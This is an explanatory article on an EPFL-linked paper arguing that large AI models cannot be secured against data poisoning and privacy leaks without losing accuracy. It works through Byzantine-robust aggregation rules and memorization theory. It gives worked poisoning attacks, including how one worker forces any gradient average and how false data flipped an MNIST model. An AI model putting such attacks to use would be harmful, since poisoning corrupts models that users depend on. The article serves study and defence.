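# Arguments from EPFL researchers that large AI models cannot be made safe

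## The claim, its authors and the ideas it relies on

A large AI model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by running the program over a vast collection of text, images or records of online behaviour. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Much of the collection comes from the public, which creates two security problems. Some people may plant misleading material to change what the model learns, and the model may reveal private things that other people wrote. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that developers cannot solve these problems without making the model perform much worse. Most of the group worked at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where Rachid Guerraoui leads a laboratory for distributed computing.

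The authors write that "securing LAIMs will require a significant accuracy loss" (LAIM is their abbreviation for large AI model). They argue that this trade-off is inherent in learning from this kind of data, so a cleverer training method will not remove it. For this reason, they reject the anticipated objection that today's flaws belong to a young technology and that engineers will fix them without reducing accuracy. A developer could still choose security, for instance by training a smaller model on fewer, checked texts, but its performance would be much lower.

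"Safety" here means security against malicious contributors and privacy leaks during training. It does not cover whether a model might pursue goals of its own. The authors apply their claim to language models, image generators, and the systems that recommend videos or target advertisements. The theorems in the paper concern a simpler task, computing an average. The authors describe what follows for large models as "a compelling case" that safety is impossible, which is less than a proof.

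### How a model learns, and how outsiders can interfere

The adjustable numbers are the model's *parameters*. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 1.5 billion of them, and GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer to an example is. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A *training step* moves the parameters a short way against the gradient and so lowers the loss.

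A model with a single parameter θ might predict the rent of a flat by multiplying the number of rooms by θ. One flat in the data has two rooms and a rent of 6 (in hundreds of francs). With θ = 1 the model predicts 2, and the loss, measured as the squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a higher θ would lower the loss. The developer multiplies the gradient by a small step size, such as 0.05, and subtracts the result from θ, which becomes 1.8. The loss on this flat falls to 5.76. A language model learns in the same way, except that it predicts the next word of a text, has billions of parameters and averages the gradients from many examples at each step.

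*Poisoning* means putting misleading data into a training set to change what the model learns. The first version of the paper, *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* (2022), gives a simple example: propagandists fill the web with their message, developers collect those pages as training data, and the model repeats the message to its users. A *privacy leak* occurs when a model reveals personal information from its training data. In the authors' example, somebody types "what is Mr. X's home address?" and the model supplies it.

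### From Byzantine generals to poisoned gradients

The theory behind the paper began in distributed computing, where many machines share one task and the designer has to plan for some of them going wrong. In 1982 Leslie Lamport and co-authors described the worst case as a story about Byzantine generals who surround a city. The generals must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors who may send any message to anyone. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) recounts in its overview of the field that no method can protect the generals unless more than two-thirds of them are loyal, so a group of three cannot cope with even one traitor.

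Engineers have since used *Byzantine* for any component that may behave arbitrarily, whether because of a software bug, broken hardware or a hacker. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) also counts data poisoning as Byzantine behaviour, since a machine with maliciously labelled data can corrupt the shared model too.

Peva Blanchard, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Julien Stainer, all then at EPFL, applied the idea to training models in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). They considered a trusted central server that holds the parameters and sends them to N workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its share of the data and sends it back. The server averages the gradients and takes a training step. Up to f workers are Byzantine, meaning that they know everything the others send, may collude, and may report any vector (list of numbers) in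 place of a gradient. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Machine Learning with Adversaries*.

Their first result was that a single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector U by sending N × U minus the sum of what everyone else sent. In the rent example, suppose that nine of ten workers honestly report a gradient of −16 and the attacker's target is +16. The attacker reports 10 × 16 + 144 = 304, so the average becomes 16 and θ moves the wrong way, from 1 to 0.2. This also works against any fixed weighting of the workers, as long as the attacker's own weight is not zero.

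The server could instead use the submitted vector closest to all the others, but this protects against only one Byzantine worker. If there are two, one can send an enormous vector that moves the average far from the honest vectors, and the other can submit that average. Searching every group of N − f vectors for the most tightly packed one would take too long, because the number of groups grows exponentially. Blanchard and colleagues instead proposed Krum, a rule named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. It ignores distant vectors by scoring each vector on the sum of its squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the vector with the lowest score. With ten workers and one attacker, each vector is scored against seven neighbours. An honest −16 scores 0 and the false 304 scores 716,800, so the server uses an honest gradient.

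Krum works if N is greater than 2f + 2, so it tolerates Byzantine workers up to almost half of the total. The EPFL group presented it in *Brief Announcement* (2017) as the first aggregation rule for this kind of training with a proof of Byzantine tolerance. Two months after the first EPFL preprint, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) published a different method in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It also came with proofs and tolerates Byzantine behaviour in just under half of the machines.

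The later paper grew out of the conditions in the proof for Krum. Honest workers must draw their data independently from one common source, so that each honest gradient is right on average. The honest gradients must also lie close together compared with the length of the true gradient, and in the proof their spread grows with the square root of d, the number of parameters. Each worker can reduce the spread by using more data per step, but this only helps where honest workers differ by chance. If the workers represent people with different opinions and ways of writing, their gradients will differ however much data each worker supplies. El-Mhamdi and colleagues now call the assumption of a common source "dangerously unrealistic" for large models, and they list the 2017 paper, which two of them co-wrote, among the theoretical work that relies on it.

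### The authors and the two versions

The first version is dated 30 September 2022 and has seven authors. The 2023 version has eight. The two title pages give these affiliations:

| Author | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi | École Polytechnique | École Polytechnique; Calicarpa |
| Sadegh Farhadkhani | EPFL | EPFL |
| Rachid Guerraoui | EPFL | EPFL |
| Nirupam Gupta | EPFL | EPFL |
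| Lê-Nguyên Hoang | Tournesol Association | Calicarpa; Tournesol Association |
| Rafaël Pinot | EPFL | EPFL |
| Sébastien Rouault | (not an author) | Calicarpa |
| John Stephan | EPFL | EPFL |

École Polytechnique, near Paris, is separate from EPFL. Rouault co-founded Calicarpa, an information security and machine learning company, in 2023, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's profile *Dr. Sébastien Rouault*. Hoang is president of the Tournesol Association, which runs a platform that collects people's judgments about which online content deserves promotion. So three of the eight authors had no post at EPFL when the second version came out. El-Mhamdi and Rouault had earlier written their doctoral theses there, and Hoang had worked there on AI security, according to a profile in Polytechnique Insights.

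"SoK" in the first title stands for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for a survey of a field, and the paper is largely a survey. Its central claim and two theorems are the same in both versions. The second version replaces "foundation models" with "large AI models" and "Byzantine" users with "poisoners". It also adds material on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and discusses the hidden instructions that developers place ahead of a user's prompt. It omits a passage that used a then unpublished result to argue that a handful of poisoned examples, perhaps even one, could make a model fail on a chosen input if the model had far more parameters than training examples.

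Some of the wording became milder in 2023. In 2022 the authors wrote in a heading that differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy, "is flawed"; in 2023 they wrote that its standard form "is not sufficient". The moratorium they call for at the end covered the development, deployment and commercialization of such models in 2022, but only deployment and commercialization in 2023. The revision went further in one respect, adding a demand that regulators presume large models break the law until their developers show otherwise.

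### The dispute with Google

El-Mhamdi worked part-time at Google, though neither title page mentions it. An undated Polytechnique Insights profile, *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, lists him as both an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google. According to a footnote in both versions of the paper, "this very paper has long been stalled by Google's approval system" because of one author's second affiliation. The footnote is attached to a passage about technology companies that press their researchers to "strike a positive tone".

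The New York Times reported in April 2023, in an article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, that Google refused in January 2022 to let El-Mhamdi publish the paper. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, though a presentation to executives later warned of similar privacy violations. El-Mhamdi declined to make the changes and released the paper through École Polytechnique. He resigned from Google in 2023, citing in part "research censorship", and said that the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" its benefits. He kept his academic post, and École Polytechnique (2026) still described him as one of its professors in May 2026.

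A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told the newspaper that the company continued "to make responsible A.I. a top priority" and relied on its principles and internal governance to share its advances responsibly. He did not address El-Mhamdi's paper. The article does not specify the changes that the reviewers wanted, so it is unclear whether they objected to the mathematics, the conclusions or the demands on industry. Together, the footnote and the article show that the first public version appeared about eight months after the refusal.

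Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer, made a stronger claim in a May 2023 note on the revised paper. He wrote that the authors had "apparently" worked for Google and had to tone down the first version, and that they updated it after leaving. He named no source, and the texts do not support his account. Only one author had a post at Google. The 2022 version already contains the complaint about Google and the call for a moratorium, and the revision softened several of its phrases.

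### The argument step by step

El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not number their premises. Put in order, their reasoning runs as follows.

1. **Accurate models need user-generated data.** There is too little checked text to train them on, so developers turn to web pages, social media and perhaps private messages. Some of the people who write these are malicious, and many reveal things about themselves or others.
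2. **Accurate models need many parameters and memorization.** They perform best when they are large enough to fit their training examples exactly, which means storing particular examples as well as general patterns.
3. **Users are heterogeneous.** Honest people complete phrases such as "my name is" or "vaccines are" in very different ways. A poisoner is therefore hard to tell from an honest user with unusual views.
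4. **Secure training is at least as hard as secure mean estimation.** Mean estimation is the task of computing the average of many users' vectors. Each training step averages gradients, and some learning problems consist of nothing but finding an average, so a method that could secure all learning could also secure averages.
5. **Robust mean estimation has an error floor.** By a theorem that the authors adapt from earlier work, poisoners can always shift the result by an amount that grows with their share of the users and with how far apart honest users' vectors may lie.
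6. **Private mean estimation has an error floor as well.** A second theorem sets a minimum error for any method that hides each user's contribution, and this minimum rises with the number of parameters and falls as more users take part.
7. **Existing fixes give no guarantee.** Developers test their models, train them further on better data and give them instructions to behave well. None of these measures comes with a proved limit on the harm that an attacker can do.

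The size and mixed data sources that make a large model accurate also raise the minimum error of any secure training method, so a developer who insists on security has to give up accuracy.

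## Whether accurate models need user-generated data, memorization and mixed sources

The first three premises concern training data and model size. None is a theorem, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues support them with word counts, earlier experiments and a comparison with the human brain. Developers have changed how they train models since 2023, so the premises need checking against recent practice as well as theory.

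### User-generated data

The first premise is that nobody can train a highly accurate model on certified data alone, meaning material that somebody trustworthy has checked. The researchers treat everything else as user-generated, including most books, because many books contain propaganda or outdated medicine. They point out that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental illness until the 1980s.

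As evidence, they compare how much text each source provides. The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words. There are about 10⁸ books of roughly 10⁵ words each, or 10¹³ words in total. A billion people typing 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in ten years, a hundred times as much as all books and about 250,000 times as much as Wikipedia (the researchers round this up to a million). The training data of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, was similarly skewed: 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia.

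These figures measure how much people write, not how much a model needs. Apertus, an open language model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about as much text as the paper's estimate for all books, and less than a fiftieth of what a billion users type in a decade. A large enough library could therefore supply that much text, although much of it would be under copyright or fail the paper's test of trustworthiness.

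The Apertus developers used filtered web data instead. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they removed every site that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from copies made years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and in nine languages they dropped the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. None of these steps establishes who wrote a text or whether it is true. The filter for personal data would also miss a home address, because it looks only for those three formats.

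Filtering of this kind does little harm to accuracy. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the sites that block AI crawlers. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5 with those sites and 42.8 without them. It was 42.6 after the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers. Medical knowledge declined without the large medical publishers. But the EPFL argument is about removing unchecked text, and this filtering partly did the opposite. The sites that opt out are often newspapers and scientific publishers, so the share of news and science fell and the share of personal blogs rose.

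Developers now rely less on human text in the later stages of training. Some of the material is synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. Apertus, for example, learned from synthetic instructions near the end of its main training run. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks, a computer checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A poisoner has fewer opportunities to tamper with this training, and it doesn't use people's private messages. But it only works on a model that can already read and write, an ability developers give it by training it on web text. It also can't teach a model the right way to describe a politician, because a computer can't check the answer. Synthetic text still depends on the web indirectly, since the model that writes it learned from web text.

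Companies also collect users' chatbot conversations, which are at least as private as social media posts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six American developers and found that all of them train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some do not. According to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026), Anthropic adopted this default in August 2025 and now keeps chats for five years instead of 30 days unless users opt out. *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026) found the same default at Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

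Outsiders cannot tell how much these chats contribute. The EU's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, which must disclose any training on user interactions, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab reviewed 80 such summaries and found vague and incomplete information, although enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

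The companies' interest in chats suggests that the chats are useful, but a model might be nearly as accurate without them. There is better evidence for a weaker premise, that developers still depend on unverified text. Systems that recommend videos or target advertisements need user-generated data almost by definition, because they have to predict users' behaviour.

### Why rare cases call for memorization

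The second premise combines two claims, that accurate models must memorize and that they must be very large. For the first, the authors rely on a theory that Feldman (2019) set out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. It begins with a measure of how far a model has memorized the label of one training example:

memorization = (chance of the right label after training on all the data) − (chance of the right label after training on all the data except this example)

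Suppose a model labels a photograph of a rare bird correctly 95% of the time when the photograph is in its training data, and 10% of the time when it isn't. The value is then 0.85, and the model has memorized the label. If the second figure is 90%, the value is only 0.05, because the model could work out the label from other photographs.

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many groups, such as species of bird seen from particular angles. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, some groups will appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of around 1 in n, so they will turn up again, and remembering the single example helps. Others are outliers that will hardly ever recur. The learner cannot tell from one example which kind it has seen, so it has to memorize them all to avoid losing the useful ones.

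Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. Each of these that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error rate on new cases. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses is wrong nine times in ten, so not memorizing these examples raises the error rate by about 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. This is a large increase, since the lowest possible error rate in this setting is about 15%.

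A label is only a small part of an example, and storing it need not reveal anything private. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved a stronger result. In one of their tasks, each example is a string of k zeros and ones, and each class has fixed values at a few secret positions and random noise everywhere else. Suppose that k is 10,000 and a class fixes about 100 positions. A learner with one example of the class has about 100 meaningful digits and about 9,900 meaningless ones, and cannot tell them apart. To recognize the next member of the class reliably, it must keep information about most of the string. For such tasks, every learner with close to the best possible accuracy, whatever its training method or type of model, stores a number of bits proportional to n × k about its n examples. This is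 a fixed fraction of the whole dataset, and it consists of details that are irrelevant to the task.

With more data, the learner needs to memorize less. A second example of the same class matches the first at all 100 fixed positions but at only about half of the others, so the learner can discard some 4,950 positions. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated that with m examples of a class, the amount the learner must memorize shrinks roughly as k/4ᵐ in this task. In a more natural task, where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in k dimensions, it shrinks as k/m. They also show that in the second task, collecting more examples is the only way to memorize less without losing accuracy.

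It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language. Feldman and colleagues argue that a language model implicitly sorts contexts into clusters, many of them rare, when it predicts the next word. But Brown and colleagues concede that their proofs treat the groups as independent, which is "a significant simplification for a model of natural language or images". In real text, knowledge of one rare subject often helps with another. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also calls it unclear whether the results extend to typical datasets. Memorization may still be useful where it is not strictly necessary, because a model that has memorized rare items can handle new combinations of them (*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, 2025).

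If the theory does carry over, accurate models have to memorize rare examples, which are the ones where memorization does the most harm. A fact that appears once in the data is more likely to be private information about someone than a fact that appears a thousand times. A false statement about an obscure subject that appears only once also looks just like a true one, so a model that memorizes such true statements will tend to memorize the false ones too.

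### How much a model can store

El-Mhamdi and colleagues go further than Feldman's theory, since they expect the best models to memorize their entire training data. Later measurements suggest that today's language models cannot do this.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits of information. Random data has no pattern to learn, so if a trained model helps compress a sequence into fewer bits, it must have stored the difference. The researchers enlarged the dataset until the total amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

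Other methods give different values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with invented facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels.

Even the high end of this range is far too small for a model to store its whole training set. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. A token of ordinary text takes a couple of bits even after good compression, so the model has room for roughly one token in a thousand. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and this model is 400 times larger, but the figure would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred to change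 the conclusion.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize until they are full and then store less about each passage as the dataset grows. Once the dataset was large and free of duplicates, the models reproduced passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen.

Apertus provides a full-scale test. Its developers trained it with a "Goldfish" objective, which skips about 2% of the tokens when calculating the loss, so the model is never trained to predict every token of a passage. They also planted passages from old books in the training data, between 1 and 128 times each, and later prompted the model with the beginning of each passage. On average, its continuations overlapped with the originals no more than with unrelated text. It closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US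 Constitution, which appear across the web in slightly different layouts. The choice of tokens to skip depends on the preceding 50 tokens, so a copy with different line breaks trains the model on tokens that were skipped in another copy. Despite the restriction, Apertus came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests.

So a model can be accurate without reciting its training data. But the Apertus test measured word-for-word recall, and a model can reveal a person's illness in different words. A model that stores a few documents completely and most others not at all could also average 0.002 bits per token.

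The proportions are different in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a small dataset. Developers often add a small set of new parameters, called a LoRA adapter, and train only those. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per adapter parameter on one model and describes this as a lower bound. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 2.5 megabytes, more than the text of many companies' customer files.

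### The comparison with the brain

El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim that accurate models must be very large. They cite experiments in which bigger language models did better, and an argument they attribute to Alan Turing. The brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If only 1% of them are essential to a human-level conversation, a model needs at least 10¹³ parameters to hold one. They call this an oversimplification in a footnote, but they expect a fuller account of the brain to raise the number.

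Turing (1950) cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the lower ones and thought that only a very small fraction was used for thinking. He would be "surprised if more than 10⁹" were required for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. That is half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 10⁹ bits would fit into about 280 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 had.

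Turing's guess was probably too low, but the paper's figure of 10¹³ is too high. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of that, and models of that size converse fluently. The 1% is an unsourced assumption, and there is no evidence that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter.

The authors argue more convincingly in the same passage that people expect a large model to know far more than any single person, and that storing knowledge takes up space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about 10¹² parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database, after seeing each one 100 times. A developer can reduce the number of parameters needed by letting the model look facts up, so size matters most for a model that has to answer from memory.

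### Two kinds of difference between users

The third premise is *heterogeneity*, the wide differences between honest users' data that give rise to the minimum error in the poisoning theorem. For example, the researchers note that some people would complete the sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with Roger Federer, and others with Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal. These differences would remain however much each person wrote, which makes the heterogeneity *fundamental*. The researchers also point out that readers can often identify the author of a message from style alone, which would be impossible if everyone wrote alike.

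*Empirical* heterogeneity arises even between people with identical views and habits, because each supplies only a small sample. To calculate its size, suppose a user has m data points, each giving a gradient with d coordinates, one per parameter. Let each coordinate vary around its true value with variance σ², independently of the others.

1. Averaging m independent values divides the variance by m, so each coordinate of the user's average gradient has variance σ²/m.
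2. The squared distance between this average and the true gradient is the sum of d squared errors. Its expected value is dσ²/m.
3. The typical distance is the square root of that, σ√(d/m).

For a model the size of GPT-2, d is 1.5 billion. With 1,000 data points and σ = 1, the distance is √1,500,000, or about 1,225. Quadrupling the data only halves the distance. The user would need 1.5 billion data points to bring it down to 1. A user writing 300 words a day would take nearly 14,000 years to produce that many, counting every word as a data point.

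Two users' average gradients can differ because their true gradients differ and because each average is computed from limited data. If the true gradients are a distance D apart, the expected squared distance between the averages is D² + 2dσ²/m, where d is the dimension of the gradients, σ² is the noise variance per coordinate, and m is the number of data points per user. More data shrinks the second term but doesn't change D².

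The calculation probably exaggerates the distance because it assumes that every coordinate varies independently and by the same amount. If the gradients vary in only 1,000 directions, then 1,000 replaces d and the distance in the example falls from 1,225 to 1. On the other hand, the authors cite evidence that language data occasionally produces extremely large gradients, which make a small sample less representative than the formula suggests. Empirical heterogeneity matters mainly to a defence that compares users with each other, because ordinary training pools everybody's examples and much of the chance variation cancels out.

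### Whether a model has to average its users

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the usual loss is lowest when these probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 50 of 100 people write Federer, 30 Williams and 20 Nadal, the ideal model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The tennis example seems to imply that the model must settle on one answer, but the ideal model reproduces the disagreement.

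The model can also use context, so that Federer becomes much more likely after "I grew up in Basel and never missed one of his matches". With enough context, a model can learn one rule that works for everybody, roughly "people who write like this tend to say that". In the ideal case, a single set of parameters minimizes every user's loss. Each honest user's true gradient is then zero at that point, so the fundamental heterogeneity disappears even though the users still disagree about tennis.

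This objection to the third premise is serious, but it has limits. A recommendation system has to pick which video to show next, and a chatbot usually gives one answer to a question about vaccines, so somebody's view has to prevail. Users' gradients also still differ during training, before the model has learned the common rule.

A model that uses context can still be poisoned, because anyone can claim to come from Basel. Suppose ten poisoners join the 100 people above and all write Nadal. His share rises from 20% to 27%. But if those ten also say they grew up in Basel, and only ten honest users say the same, all of whom write Federer, then Nadal's share in that context rises from zero to 50%. A model that distinguishes more finely between contexts has fewer honest examples of each, so a poisoner needs fewer false ones.

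The privacy problem gets worse in the same way. Learning how football fans or doctors write reveals little about any one of them. But the best predictor of a person's words is often their name, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a model could learn to connect users' names with what they write. Someone who appears only a few times in the data is the rare case in Feldman's theory, where accuracy depends on memorizing the individual. A developer can avoid part of the problem by having the model take personal details from the current conversation, so that it only needs to learn general patterns in training. The model would then be worse at predicting what a particular person thinks when the conversation gives no clue.

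## Why training a model is treated as estimating an average

The fourth premise is that training a model securely is at least as hard as computing an average securely. This premise connects the two theorems of El-Mhamdi and colleagues to large models.

### From users' losses to users' gradients

Suppose N users supply data. User n's loss, Lₙ(θ), adds up the model's errors on everything that user wrote, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The developer looks for the θ that minimizes the total:

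Loss(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_N(θ) + R(θ)

R(θ) is a regularization term, which penalizes extreme parameter values. The gradient (∇) of a sum is the sum of the gradients. So if each user n contributes the vector gₙ = N∇Lₙ + ∇R, the gradient of the total loss equals the average of g₁ to g_N.

In the earlier rent example, suppose θ is 1 and three users submit one flat each: two rooms for 6, one room for 2, and three rooms for 6. The gradients are −16, −2 and −18, which average −12. With a step size of 0.05, θ rises to 1.6. Averaging the losses instead of adding them only changes the step size. With large models, developers use a random batch of examples at each step, and the batch's average gradient approximates the average over all the data.

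In the least-squares problem, each user has a preferred vector xₙ, and their loss is ‖θ − xₙ‖², the squared distance between that vector and the model's parameters θ. If three users prefer 2, 3 and 7, the total loss is (θ − 2)² + (θ − 3)² + (θ − 7)². Its gradient is 2(3θ − 12), which is zero at θ = 4, the mean of the three numbers. The same calculation works for any number of users and parameters, so the model that minimizes the total loss in this problem is the mean of the users' vectors.

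A method that secured every learning problem would therefore have to secure mean estimation too. Poisoners can always shift an estimated mean by some minimum amount, so no such method exists.

### An equivalence with robust averaging

An overlapping group of researchers had already turned this argument into a theorem in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020). In their setting, n nodes, which may be machines or social media accounts, train together without a trusted server. Each node keeps its own data, up to f nodes are Byzantine, and messages may arrive arbitrarily late.

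The honest nodes must finish with almost identical parameters, at a point where the gradient of their average loss has length at most about C × K. K is the largest gap between two honest nodes' gradients at the same parameters, and C is a constant that depends on the method and is smaller for better methods.

The researchers compared this with a task they named averaging agreement. Each node starts with a vector, and the nodes exchange messages until the honest ones hold almost the same vector. The result must lie within C × D of the average of the honest starting vectors, where D is the largest distance between any two of them. They proved that a method for either task yields a method for the other, with practically the same C.

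To train their models, the nodes run averaging agreement on their gradients at each step and update their parameters with the result. They then run it again on the parameters so that their models don't drift apart.

The other direction uses the least-squares problem, in which a node with the vector x has the loss ‖θ − x‖². At any θ, two nodes' gradients differ by twice the distance between their vectors, so K = 2D. The length of the average loss's gradient is twice the distance from θ to the mean of the vectors, so a learning method that shortens this gradient to C × 2D ends within C × D of the mean.

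So any limit on averaging agreement is also a limit on learning. For example, the researchers proved that neither task is possible in such a network unless more than two-thirds of the nodes are honest. If messages arrive on time, an honest majority is enough.

The theorem also covers the irregular losses of neural networks, but its guarantee is weak for them. A small gradient shows only that training has reached a flat part of the loss, where the model could be poor or good.

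### From false gradients to false data

The limits on averaging assume that an attacker can send any vector. Someone who plants text on the web has less freedom, because the developer computes the gradient from that text. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some settings this more restricted attacker can do just as much harm.

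They studied personalized learning, where each user n has a personal model θₙ and everybody shares a global model ρ. Training minimizes the users' losses plus a penalty on the distance between ρ and each personal model. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Each user's loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so training cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point.
- The step size stays constant.
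- A user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the personal model they want, whatever the others submit. The researchers proved this for linear and logistic regression, two simple methods for predicting numbers and categories.

If an attacker can steer the global model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that settle at a fixed value, then a false dataset can also bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The reverse is also true. The first step of the proof is to find a personal model that would pull on the global model as strongly as the false gradients do. The attacker then invents enough data to make the system learn that personal model.

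For example, suppose there are nine honest users and one attacker, and the penalty is the squared distance. Each honest user submits many listings for flats that cost 3 per room. The global model is then the average of the ten personal models. To make it predict 4 per room, the attacker needs a personal model that predicts 10 × 4 − 9 × 3 = 13 per room, and gets one by submitting many listings at that price.

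The researchers tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 false examples, about 3% of the data, including images with impossible pixel values. An attack using only valid images also worked but needed many more. The false-gradient attack failed when the researchers replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance, which limits each user's influence on the model.

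Later work found a difference between the effects of poisoned data and false gradients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes, which affects how well the model does on new data. For convex losses and a leading robust method, poisoned data adds an amount proportional to f/(n − f) to this change. Once at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, false gradients can add an amount that grows like √(f/(n − 2f)). With f = 49 attackers among n = 100 workers, the first expression is about 1 and the second about 5, ignoring constants.

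The results are compatible because they assume different poisoners. Farhadkhani and colleagues let the poisoner tailor the false data to everyone else's data, while Boudou and colleagues make the poisoner commit to a dataset in advance. A Byzantine worker can watch the training and change tactics, so a limit that assumes arbitrary gradients may overstate what somebody can do by planting web pages.

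### Replacements for the plain average

A *robust aggregation rule* replaces the plain average in each training step. The table applies the main rules to the numbers 2, 3, 4, 11 and 100, where 100 comes from an attacker. The honest mean is 5, N is 5 and f is 1.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Add up the vectors and divide by N | 24 |
| Krum | Choose the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours | 3 |
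| Coordinate-wise median | Take the middle value of each coordinate separately | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | In each coordinate, drop the f highest and f lowest values and average the rest | 6 |
| Geometric median | Find the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors | 4 |
| Clipped mean | Start from a guess, shorten each vector's difference from it to a set limit, and add the average of these differences to the guess | 4.6 (guess 4, limit 3) |

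Krum scores each number by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then returns the number with the lowest score. The 3 scores 1² + 1² = 2 and the 100 scores 89² + 96² = 17,137, so Krum returns 3. The trimmed mean drops 2 and 100 and averages 3, 4 and 11 to get 6. If the attacker sends a million instead of 100, the plain average rises to 200,004 and the other results stay the same.

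The coordinate-wise and geometric medians agree for single numbers but can differ for vectors. For (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three values in each position are zero. The geometric median is the centre of the triangle the three points form, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

Many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the vectors with the lowest Krum scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

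Boudou and colleagues use a common definition of robustness. For any n − f of the vectors, the squared distance between the rule's output and their average must be at most κ times their variance in the direction where they vary most, where κ is a fixed number. The condition covers every such group because the server doesn't know which vectors came from honest users. It allows a larger error when honest users differ more. A rule that meets it may still fail to protect a trained model with many parameters, as *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) shows for the geometric median.

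### When learning can be secured

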